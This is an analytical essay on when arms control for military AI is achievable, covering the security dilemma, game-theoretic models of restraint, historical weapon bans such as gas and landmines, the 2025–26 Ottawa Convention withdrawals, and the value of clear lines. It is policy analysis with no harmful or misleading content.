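# Conditions under which arms control for military AI is achievable

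## What arms control is and why rivals sometimes agree to it

Arms control is mutual restraint by states in developing, holding, deploying or using weapons. It can rest on a treaty, an informal understanding or an unwritten practice. The modern idea took shape around 1960, when American strategists, thinking mostly about nuclear missiles, argued that hostile governments could share military interests and act on them without first becoming friends. Armed forces now use machine learning for tasks as different as supply planning and target selection, and governments have started to ask whether the same reasoning applies to these uses.

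Most writers still use the definition of arms control from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they describe a country's military relation with its potential enemies as a mixture of conflict and shared interest. Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, limiting the costs and risks of arms competition, and curtailing the violence if war comes anyway. On this view, arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for.

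Reducing the number of weapons is not one of the aims. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, leaves open whether the level of armament would fall. Henry Kissinger, in a rival definition that Arms Control Wonk also collects, made it a precondition that both sides strive for retaliatory forces the other could not destroy, which means building weapons. Donald Brennan, who edited a 1961 volume on the subject, proposed that a control measure should reduce the dangers of existing arms policy by more than the risk it adds.

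The political scientist Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that most people who cared about disarmament in the 1950s thought it had to wait until the superpowers got along, or that it would itself make them get along. The new claim that the superpowers had a common interest in military policy sounded odd, because that was where everyone had located their sharpest conflict. The claim makes sense only if both sides can lose a war, so that what helps the enemy doesn't always hurt you. There is then at least one outcome both sides prefer to fighting, and a measure that makes the enemy less nervous may be worth some sacrifice.

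Governments also negotiate for less cooperative reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces three purposes to three theories of why wars happen. People who blame arms industries and military establishments want disarmament. People who blame certain kinds of weapons want stability, meaning limits on whatever rewards attack. People who blame certain aggressive states want advantage, meaning tighter limits on the adversary than on themselves. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty served more than one of these purposes. It capped battleships and restricted fortified bases in the Pacific, which made attack harder for everybody, but it also let the United States and Britain hold Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs. Signing a treaty is therefore weak evidence of goodwill, but the Schelling and Halperin definition still holds because it requires only that interests overlap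 somewhere.

### Where a limit can bite, and what counts as success

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort limits by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Some limits block access to the underlying technology, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to do. Others allow access to the technology but forbid possession of the weapon, as do the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, which prohibit developing, producing or stockpiling them. Arms-limitation treaties such as the Washington Naval Treaty permit possession but cap the numbers. Other rules restrict only use, so a state may keep the weapon but may not use it in certain ways, or at all.

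Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as a success if states develop, build, deploy or use less of a weapon than they otherwise would, even without a formal agreement. An agreement that doesn't change what states do has failed. Early in the twentieth century, states agreed to limit submarine warfare and bombing from the air, and at first they held back in wartime. Restraint collapsed when they found the rules hard to follow in practice. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held so far. Most cases fall somewhere in between. Some states have violated the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but Scharre and Lamberth still count these bans among the most successful agreements, since a limit that is sometimes broken can still spare many people.

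Judging arms control by behaviour can mislead, because a state may leave a weapon unused for reasons that have nothing to do with its rival. The European powers did not use poison gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. This is a standard example of mutual restraint, but Jervis allows that one side or the other may have miscalculated its own interests. To credit arms control, one needs some reason to think the state would have acted differently if its rival had not held back.

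In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By the same standard, this informal limit on use succeeds if it changes what the two armed forces do.

Such cases are exceptions. States usually compete in military technology without limits, partly because, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, trust is scarcest during intense rivalry and war, when restraint would do the most good. They also doubt that international disapproval restrains anyone once fighting starts, and attribute wartime restraint to fear of reprisal instead.

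### What military AI covers

Military AI means machine learning and related software that armed forces use, from logistics and targeting advice to weapons that select targets. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists decision support for military operations, work against piracy and terrorism, and border policing. Military AI also includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Software that schedules truck repairs is military AI too, but states probably have little reason to want a treaty about it.

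Diplomacy on military AI is recent. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, and the first gathering on it under UN auspices was a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Talks on autonomous weapons began earlier but have achieved little more. The November 2026 talks ended without a firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

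Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, because AI is a general-purpose technology that civilians develop and use widely, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. The question of whether states can control military AI therefore has to be asked separately for each use.

### The security dilemma

Two states that both prefer peace can still end up in an arms race. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe, so they arm in turn. The classic treatment is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and a navy that large could also raid any coast,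 stop any trade and cut off any colony. The British thought of their fleet as defensive, but the Germans saw that their own colonies and merchant ships were vulnerable to it.

Governments make this worse by misreading each other. A government that knows its own weapons are for defence tends to assume that everyone else knows it too, so it takes any objection as an admission of aggressive intent. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told a Senate committee that a nation which felt the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. If the Soviet government was frightened, Acheson would have read any expression of that fear as guilt.

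How badly the dilemma bites depends, for Jervis, on two variables.

One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other army and take its land than to hold your own. This depends on both money and timing. Suppose fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of attacking power. If one side spends an extra dollar, the other responds with fifty cents, the first responds with twenty-five, and the increases shrink until the race stops. If it takes two dollars to offset one, each response is bigger than the last. In a crisis, if striking first brings a large advantage, even a peaceful government may attack, because it compares attacking with being attacked rather than with peace.

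The other variable is whether forces for attack look different from forces for defence. If they do, peaceful states can recognise each other, they get warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons, and they have an obvious treaty to sign, a ban on those weapons. Fortifications are an easy case because they can't be used to invade. Jervis gives a less obvious example from nuclear weapons. Land-based missiles can retaliate against cities, but they can also destroy the other side's land-based missiles, so each new one looks like a threat whatever its owner intends. Submarine-based missiles were too inaccurate for most military targets when he wrote, and they can't be used to find other submarines. Two states that rely on them can each build as many as they like without the other having to respond.

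Many people have denied that offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they covered its advancing troops. *The Purposes of Arms Control* records further objections from scholars, who argue that states cannot tell which kind of weapon an adversary is deploying and do not make foreign policy by weapon type anyway. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied to views like Madariaga's that some weapons clearly belong to one category even if no precise line separates the two. He was probably right, and on that view the distinction holds for forts and some submarines, but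 many other weapons remain hard to classify.

Put the two variables together and there are four situations, which Jervis illustrates partly with real periods and partly with imaginary ones:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | No state can protect itself without menacing others, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | Arming still alarms the neighbours, but it adds more to one's own safety than it takes from theirs. Most periods of history. |
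| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and they get warning, but aggression may still pay. Imaginary case: missile submarines that an enemy can easily hunt down. | States can arm for defence without alarming anyone, and attacks fail. Imaginary case: both superpowers rely on submarines that nobody can find. |

The entry for 1914 needs an important qualification. Trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that Europe would have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood their own weapons. But governments act on the payoffs they think they face, and these leaders raced to mobilise because they believed attack would win quickly, as it had for Bismarck.

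Much of military AI probably belongs in the upper row of the table, where offensive and defensive weapons cannot be told apart. A model that recognises aircraft for an air-defence battery is similar to one that recognises tanks for an attack drone, and an outsider cannot tell from the hardware which one is loaded. It is much harder to choose the column, which depends on whether AI favours offence or defence. After the 1973 war, analysts with a full record of real combat to study first concluded that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but further study left Jervis unable to give a firm judgement either way. A confident judgement about AI would need to explain why it is more reliable than those earlier assessments.

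### Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma

The table describes when states frighten each other. Whether they can agree to stop also depends on what each would do if it were not frightened, and two simple games separate the possibilities. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected. Translated into arms:

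| What happens | Rank in the stag hunt | Rank in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Best | Second |
| You arm, the rival holds back | Second | Best |
| Both arm | Third | Third |
| You hold back, the rival arms | Worst | Worst |

The two games differ only in the top two rows, but they call for very different diplomacy. In a stag hunt, states arm only because they doubt each other, so reassurance is enough. This is why some theorists hope that good monitoring could eliminate the security dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a perfectly reassured state cheats, because it most wants to arm alone. Cooperation then requires changing the payoffs or making the game go on long enough that cheating leads to later losses.

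In practice, governments may not even consider the outcome in which both sides hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if only Britain built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money to stay where they were. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

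Jervis thinks the worst of the four outcomes, holding back while the rival arms, drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island, while Austria had strong powers on all sides and could not wait for an aggressor to show itself. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about whether the country could survive a rival's lead. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets built the bomb first.

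### When restraint lasts: a worked example

Repetition can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma, and we can calculate when it does. A state's payoff is T (temptation) if it arms alone, R (reward) if both states hold back, P (punishment) if both arm, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it holds back alone, with T > R > P > S. Suppose two states play repeatedly, and each holds back until the other arms, then arms forever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round relative to the current one. This weight reflects both the state's patience and the chance that there will be a next round.

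A state that keeps holding back gets R every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiply both by (1 − δ) and rearrange, and the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If a breakthrough raises the payoff for arming alone to T = 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. A state with δ = 0.6 keeps the agreement in the first case but breaks it in the second, even though it is no more aggressive than before.

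The formula assumes that the victim notices a breach after one round. If detection takes n rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them, and δⁿ must meet the threshold instead of δ. With the original payoffs, δ must be at least about 0.71 if cheating goes undetected for two rounds, and about 0.79 for three. Slow detection can therefore make cooperation as hard to sustain as a larger T would.

The formula omits S, even though Jervis puts so much weight on it, because it assumes that two states already trust each other's strategy and tests only whether one of them would gain by breaking faith. S matters once a state doubts its rival. Suppose the rival is either a conditional cooperator, with probability p, or a state that will arm no matter what. Keep T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, and set S = 0 and δ = 0.75. Opening with restraint then beats opening with arms if p is above 0.2. If S is −10, so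 that one round of being exploited is a disaster, the required p rises to about 0.73. A deal can therefore fail even when both states are conditional cooperators, if either thinks the other is too unlikely to be one.

This model is highly simplified. Real governments forgive some breaches, and they should, because under a rule of permanent retaliation one false alarm ends cooperation for good. Meeting the threshold also only makes restraint possible. Two states that each expect the other to arm will both arm, whatever the value of δ. The model also gives both sides the same R, whereas real rivals bargain over who gives up what, and some care more about the rival's gain than their own. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes how this bargaining can prevent talks from starting, because a government that looks eager for a deal invites the other side to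 demand concessions in return. He suggests that Beijing's handling of the crisis hotline follows the same logic. The more Washington stresses the line's importance, the more clearly Beijing can signal resolve by not answering.

### What AI might do to the payoffs

People often claim that military AI is fast, that it rewards whoever develops it first, and that nobody can tell how good it is. Each claim, if true, would affect a different part of a state's decision about whether to agree to arms control with a rival.

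Speed could mean speed in battle or speed of development. If software compresses a crisis into minutes, a state can no longer wait to see what its rival does, and the pressure to strike first rises. Faster development could keep a state that has been cheated from recovering before the damage is done, which would lower S. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other.

A first-mover advantage raises T and lowers S together, the worst combination in the example above. An extreme first-mover advantage also shortens the game. Suppose a state weights next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's, but believes there is a 30 percent chance each year that somebody's breakthrough will settle the contest for good. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is above the 0.5 threshold but below the 0.75 one.

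Uncertainty about capabilities can either hinder or encourage cooperation. If a rival's software is opaque, cheating takes longer to notice and p is harder to estimate confidently. But uncertainty about one's *own* systems ought to reduce the temptation to cheat, since an unreliable lead is worth less than a reliable one. Jervis observes that even leaders who see every sign of a quick victory tend to hesitate, because wars set off events they cannot control. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that the game cannot resolve.

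Governments do voice these claims. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, reports that 156 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, with 5 against and 8 abstaining. The risks named in the resolution include an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) is the Secretary-General's summary of what states submitted on the opportunities and challenges of military AI. These sources are good evidence of what governments fear but poor evidence that the fear is correct, because a vote does not measure T or S. Stronger evidence for the first-mover claim would be something like a case in which an army's lead in AI won it a result that its rival could not undo after catching up. For the claim about speed in battle, it would be crises or realistic exercises in which automation took the decision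 away from people who would have waited.

The fears still matter, for the same reason 1914 does. If leaders believe that the first state to field some system will win, they will act as if T is high, whether or not they are right. Such a belief, if false, could wreck a bargain that the true payoffs would have sustained.

Beliefs about P matter too, but in a different direction. If leaders saw an unlimited race as a serious danger to themselves, so that P fell from 1 to −3 (with S lower still), the threshold in the original example would drop from 0.5 to 0.25. But if mutual arming looks even worse than being exploited, the game becomes chicken, and each side is tempted to act recklessly so that the other backs down. Today's great powers seem far from that point. Weisiger, writing about nuclear arms control, thinks they show little interest in limits mainly because their leaders do not see failure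 to agree as very dangerous. It took the Cuban Missile Crisis to persuade their predecessors, and he sees nothing comparable since.

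## Military value weighed against horror

Whether leaders fear an unlimited race depends partly on the weapon they would be racing to build. The usual explanation for why states limit some weapons and not others is that they give up a weapon when its perceived horror exceeds its military value. Scharre and Lamberth call this side of the problem desirability. A state weighs what it would lose by giving up the weapon against what it would gain if its adversaries gave it up too. They distinguish this from feasibility, which covers whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it, check on each other and bring in enough countries. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a limit is desirable if R (both hold back) is better than P (both arm). For some weapons it isn't, so states have no reason to agree to a limit even if they trust each other and can carry out inspections.

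### Three lists drawn from history

The framework builds on two earlier studies by lawyers. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) reviewed the legal history of poison, crossbows, firearms, submarines, landmines, nuclear weapons and several others, and identified six traits that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. Crootof (2015) studied only bans, comparing about nine commonly cited cases, and found eight traits that seem to make states more likely to both adopt a ban and obey it. Scharre and Lamberth revised both lists using their own case studies, which start with ancient prohibitions.

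| | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Effectiveness: useful weapons resist regulation | Ineffective weapons are easier to ban; so are weapons with a substitute for the same job | Military value lowers desirability |
| Injury and harm to civilians | Medical compatibility: weapons whose wounds field hospitals can treat resist regulation | Superfluous injury; inherently indiscriminate effect | Perceived horribleness raises desirability |
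| Upset to the existing order | Disruptiveness: disruptive weapons resist regulation | Not a factor | Part of horribleness, so it raises desirability |
| Newness and spread | Novelty: mixed record. Deployment: widely fielded weapons resist bans | Not a separate factor | Value and horror both change over time |
| Public opinion | Notoriety makes regulation easier | Public concern and campaigning help, but do not decide the matter | Not a separate factor |
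| The agreement and its members | Not a factor | Clear and narrow terms; earlier regulation; enough committed states | Feasibility: clarity, ability to comply, ability to verify, number of states needed; earlier agreements help |

All three accounts give great weight to a weapon's usefulness. Watts thinks it may matter most, and Scharre and Lamberth are sure it does. Scharre and Lamberth credit Crootof with the same view, but she declines to weigh her factors against each other and calls state commitment the best indicator of success. State commitment explains little, though, because a state's commitment to a ban is close to what we want to explain.

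Watts says a weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies who were previously out of reach or because it wins wars outright. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries cause terrible suffering, and campaigners have tried hard to outlaw them. But these weapons reach soldiers in bunkers better than almost anything else does, and states have agreed only to limit their use near civilians. Crootof adds that an effective weapon can still be easy to give up. States could do without lasers that blind permanently because lasers that dazzle temporarily also disable an enemy.

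Scharre and Lamberth, Crootof, and Watts disagree more about horror than about military value. Scharre and Lamberth think excessive injury makes states want a ban. Crootof doubts that this argument helps much by itself, because advocates have made it for nearly every modern ban, including the ones that failed. Watts makes a narrower argument, that what matters is whether a field hospital can treat the wound. States readily banned weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, while ordinary bullets and shrapnel have survived repeated attempts at regulation.

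Scharre and Lamberth also disagree with Watts about disruptive weapons. They count the threat such weapons pose to established powers as a reason for wanting arms control, while Watts counts it as a sign that arms control will fail. The medieval Church banned the crossbow, probably to protect mounted nobles, according to Watts, but the ban never worked. Repeated efforts to ban submarines, which threatened British naval supremacy, also failed. Both views can be right, because the people a weapon threatens want a ban that those who stand to gain from the weapon oppose.

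With about nine historical cases and eight factors, many of which occur together, we can't tell which factor determined the outcomes. The cases also leave out the many weapons that nobody tried to regulate. Crootof admits that each ban may be one of a kind, and Watts concedes that politics, religion, timing and even personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon.

### Nuclear weapons, gas and a bayonet

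The contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons is the standard illustration of how military value can outweigh horror when states decide which weapons to give up. Nuclear weapons kill more people, cause more suffering and do longer damage to the environment. If horror decided the matter, states would have abolished them first. Instead, states have banned chemical weapons fairly successfully, while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Scharre and Lamberth argue that this is because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective.

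The contrast shows that horror isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that states gave up chemical weapons because they were useless, since the same authors disagree about how useful they are. Watts thinks they never offered enough advantage to count as effective. Crootof thinks they have proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception to the rule that states only give up ineffective weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat of gas alone forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to notice their surroundings, breathe and aim. They think most states gave up this advantage because of the suffering gas causes and because the enemy would retaliate with gas.

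Because a rival can retaliate in kind, the military value that matters for a mutual ban is what remains once both sides have the weapon. For gas, this may be close to nothing. If both armies have it, both fight in masks, and much of the advantage cancels out. The same reasoning fits Bashar al-Assad's use of gas in Syria against his own people, who couldn't retaliate. Nuclear weapons keep their value when both sides have them, at least for governments that rely on them for deterrence, even though Watts considers it highly debatable whether they could still win a war.

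Reprisal also explains why Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War, which Scharre and Lamberth offer as a case of horror outweighing value. The bayonet's serrated edge was meant for sawing wood, but it reportedly caused grievous wounds. Germany acted without any agreement, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers they found carrying it. The bayonet had little military value, since a soldier can cut wood with a saw, but the German army probably withdrew it out of fear for its own men rather than horror at the wounds.

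Armies seldom give up anything they value unilaterally. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that unilateral restraint was rare and that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

### Landmines and the Ottawa Convention

Anti-personnel mines are a harder test, because some states have changed their minds about them twice. The Ottawa Convention, adopted in 1997 and in force since 1999, prohibits using, making, stockpiling or transferring mines that go off when a person comes near or touches them. It still allows anti-tank mines and mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Many armies had large numbers of anti-personnel mines, so by Watts's criteria they ought to have resisted a ban. He credits the ban to patient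 campaigning that stigmatized the weapon. The United States, Russia and China never joined the convention.

In 2025 five members of the Mine Ban Treaty that border Russia decided to leave it. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal on 18 March. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) gives their reasons: the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown, their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons, and leaving would signal that they would use every necessary measure to defend themselves. Finland's government began preparing to leave on 1 April. The Barents Observer reported that Finland's defence forces had concluded that mines would slow an attacker, reduce Finnish casualties and suit a conscript army because they are simple to use. MAG, a mine-clearance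 charity, dates the withdrawals to 27 December 2025 for the Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, says more countries have withdrawn in this case than from any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty does not allow Ukraine to withdraw while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected the suspension.

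Mines had hardly changed, and they were no less horrible. Tollefsen and Evans (2025) observe in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that designers have done little with them since the 1980s. They also note that casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war rose by 22 percent between 2022 and 2023, and that 84 percent of the victims whose status was known were civilians. But these governments had come to see the danger from Russia differently. Latvia came close to describing this trade-off openly in its *National Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Latvia* (2025), where it told the other members that the pursuit of ideals had to be balanced against an imminent threat. A weapon's military value therefore depends on who holds it and which enemy they face.

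### Is the claim circular?

The withdrawals fit the claim that states weigh a weapon's horror against its military value, but so would a decision to stay. One can explain any ban by assuming the weapon had little value, and any later withdrawal by assuming its value rose. If the only evidence of low value is that states gave the weapon up, then "useless weapons get banned" is true by definition.

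Latvia's reversal on landmines is a reason to be cautious about taking official judgements of military value at face value. In January 2024, nearly two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Latvian armed forces reviewed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and advised against leaving it. The Baltic Times' *Defense minister sees no reason for Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention* (2024) reports the chief of defence as saying that landmines were only a small part of the country's obstacles, did not stop mechanised infantry, and would need a lot of people to watch them day and night. Fourteen months later the Ministry of Defence, under the same minister, proposed leaving. Its announcement, *Ministry of Defence proposes Latvia's withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention* (2025), mentions a study of how effective mines are, but the conclusion it gives is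 that Latvia and its neighbours could start making them fairly quickly. It also cites solidarity with those neighbours. The Foreign Ministry later called mines an effective means of defence, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*.

Latvia's position may have changed because Russia looked more dangerous in 2025, or because the army had learned something from Ukraine. But part of the minister's argument in 2024 was that Latvia would struggle to buy mines when 164 countries had joined the treaty. The ban had created that obstacle, which mattered less once several neighbours planned to leave together. Tollefsen and Evans, who work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), likewise argue that mines are no longer cheap, partly because few production lines remain. If a ban makes a weapon scarce and expensive, anyone who assesses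 the weapon afterwards will find it of little use, even if it was useful when states banned it.

Perceived horror has the same problem. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as prohibited because they are indiscriminate, rather than because a treaty forbids them. Many people also credit the Ottawa Convention with much of the stigma now attached to mines. Scharre and Lamberth concede that states don't always come to see a weapon as inhumane for logical reasons. It is unclear, for example, why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war.

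To escape the circle, someone has to measure military value before a ban, using a test other than whether states accept the ban. A study that the ICRC commissioned in 1996 meets the first requirement. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), the study reviewed 26 conflicts since the Second World War and found no evidence that mines were indispensable or of high military value. Officers from 19 countries, most with first-hand experience of mines, endorsed it. The ICRC was hardly neutral, however, and a similar finding would be more convincing if it came from officers who wanted to keep their mines.

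Crootof's point about substitutes suggests a better way to measure military value, by the extra money, troops and casualties it would take to do the same job without the weapon. An army could estimate this before negotiations begin by running exercises with and without the weapon, and outsiders could check the results. The claim would then be refuted if states repeatedly banned weapons that were hard to replace by this measure and kept to the bans.

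Evidence about the military value of anti-personnel mines is thin. Tollefsen and Evans cite Russian and Norwegian analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war in Ukraine, which contain no significant evidence that these mines brought a measurable advantage. But they also say that reports rarely distinguish anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle mines, so such reports could easily miss an advantage. They argue that drones, sensors and precision weapons now serve the same purpose better. Ukraine has more experience with those substitutes than almost any other country, yet its president still wanted to leave the mine ban treaty, citing the needs of the battlefield (*Ukraine to exit mine ban treaty, citing war demands*, Kyiv Independent).

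### Different kinds of horror

Scharre and Lamberth put several evils under the heading of horribleness, and these are not equally easy to trade against military value.

Weapons that injure soldiers needlessly are the easiest to renounce because the extra suffering has no military value. A bullet that leaves glass in the wound, for example, is no better at putting a soldier out of action than an ordinary bullet.

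Indiscriminate weapons mostly harm civilians, but they can also harm the army that uses them. In Vietnam, Australian forces laid an 11-kilometre barrier of mines that killed 55 of their own soldiers and wounded about 250. Tollefsen and Evans estimate that this was around a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war. Still, an army may want a weapon because of its wide reach. Scharre and Lamberth find that limits on such weapons have worked only when states banned the weapon entirely.

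Instability is the danger that a weapon will set off an arms race or tempt a country to strike first. Here, horror and military value are hard to separate, because a weapon usually makes a first strike tempting by being good at destroying things. A government may want a weapon for the same reason it dreads a rival having it. The superpowers did limit anti-missile defences and intermediate-range missiles for a time, but Scharre and Lamberth think it helped that so few countries had to agree.

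### Weighing AI weapons

AI weapons don't cause a new kind of injury. As Crootof points out, a bullet from a robot sentry does the same damage as one from a human sentry. Some critics object that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person. The closest precedent for this objection may be poison, which Watts thinks offended most states' sense of honour and good faith.

How indiscriminate an autonomous weapon is depends on where an army uses it and against what. Crootof gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which attacks only radars. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun guards the demilitarised zone, where in some areas soldiers can presume that anyone they see is taking part in hostilities. An anti-personnel weapon that cannot tell a wounded soldier from one still fighting is harder to defend. Instability, which includes the arms race and the lower threshold for conflict named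 in the UN resolution on autonomous weapons, is probably the most serious charge against military AI, but it is also the horror most closely tied to its military usefulness.

Crootof argued in 2015 that armed forces already depended on autonomous weapons for tasks where people react too slowly, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a ship, and that often nothing else could do the job. The war in Ukraine has since provided a great deal of evidence about drones. In the highest estimates that Tollefsen and Evans cite, from a *Foreign Affairs* article of August 2025, drones account for up to 90 percent of destroyed armour and 80 percent of troop casualties. These figures cover all drones, including those that a person steers to the target, although the article's subtitle is a prediction that AI will be the key to victory. Measuring what autonomy adds would require comparing drones that find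 their own targets with piloted ones under the same jamming. Targeting software should be compared with the staff officers it replaces, counting wrong targets as well as speed.

In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his six criteria and concluded that states were unlikely to accept a specific ban or regulation soon, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. If they work well, states will have a stronger reason to refuse. Supporters of a ban therefore have to hope that the weapons perform poorly or that people come to find them appalling.

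There is some evidence of public revulsion, but what Crootof discusses is old. Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey found that 68 percent of Americans who had an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. Crootof objects that the question described robots that choose targets and fire with no human in the loop, without mentioning any limits on what they could attack. Governments have also expressed concern, but voting for a UN resolution commits them to very little. Their behaviour so far suggests a high tolerance for accidents. Several navies still use the Aegis air-defence system, which may have played a part when an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

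Revulsion at a weapon may come only after its use. Scharre and Lamberth note that states did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. Trabucco, a military-studies scholar at the University of Copenhagen, says one choice states now have is to wait for a first AI catastrophe to create the political will to act.

How much a limit reduces a weapon's military value depends on how the weapon is used. If a sailor had to approve every shot at an incoming missile, the ship might be lost. South Korea reportedly requires a human to authorise fire from its sentry guns, and seems to find that acceptable. Watts allows that rules can govern the use of a weapon that is hard to ban, as they have with incendiaries. Crootof prefers regulation because she expects states to accept only a ban so narrow that no weapon would count as autonomous. If they are right, governments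 will be most willing to keep a human in charge for uses where delay does little military harm, and those may not be the uses that frighten people most.

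## Clear lines and definitions

Two states that both want a limit must still observe the same one. Rivals who barely speak cannot negotiate its wording, and rivals who do negotiate must still judge each other's compliance, perhaps in the middle of a war. Scharre and Lamberth call clarity essential to a feasible limit, because ambiguous agreements risk a slide towards widespread use.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

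In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people to imagine having to meet someone in New York, with no agreed place or time and no way to communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Both choices stand out, and each person expects the other to notice that, even though neither choice is the best in any practical sense. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. In arms control, a focal point is a line so obvious that rivals expect each other to stop there without a detailed agreement.

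Gas was one of his examples. An army might use gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Each rule makes some sense, but each side would have to guess which one the other had in mind. If four partial limits look equally plausible and each side picks one at random, they match one time in four. A complete ban on gas avoids this problem because no similar rule could be mistaken for it.

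A blurred line also makes an existing deal harder to keep. Take the repeated game in which each side holds back until the other arms, and suppose that in each round there is a chance ε that somebody mistakes permitted behaviour for a breach, after which both sides arm forever. The condition for holding back becomes

δ(1 − ε) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so a state with δ = 0.6 complies with a perfectly clear rule. If misreadings occur in one round out of five, the left-hand side falls to 0.48, which is below 0.5, so the state prefers to cheat.

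Police may use tear gas on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it on enemy soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth call this rule perverse. The need for a clear line helps explain it. A soldier who sees a cloud drifting towards him can't tell which gas it is, and once some gas is legal, both sides will again argue about which gases are allowed.

We can't tell from the Second World War how much clarity contributed to restraint over gas, because fear of retaliation also encouraged restraint. Scharre and Lamberth compare a broader set of cases and find that complete bans have usually done better than rules for particular circumstances. They also acknowledge important exceptions. The American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but only two states had to agree, and the rules governed peacetime arsenals rather than conduct in battle. Simplicity probably matters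 most when there are many parties, or when they are fighting.

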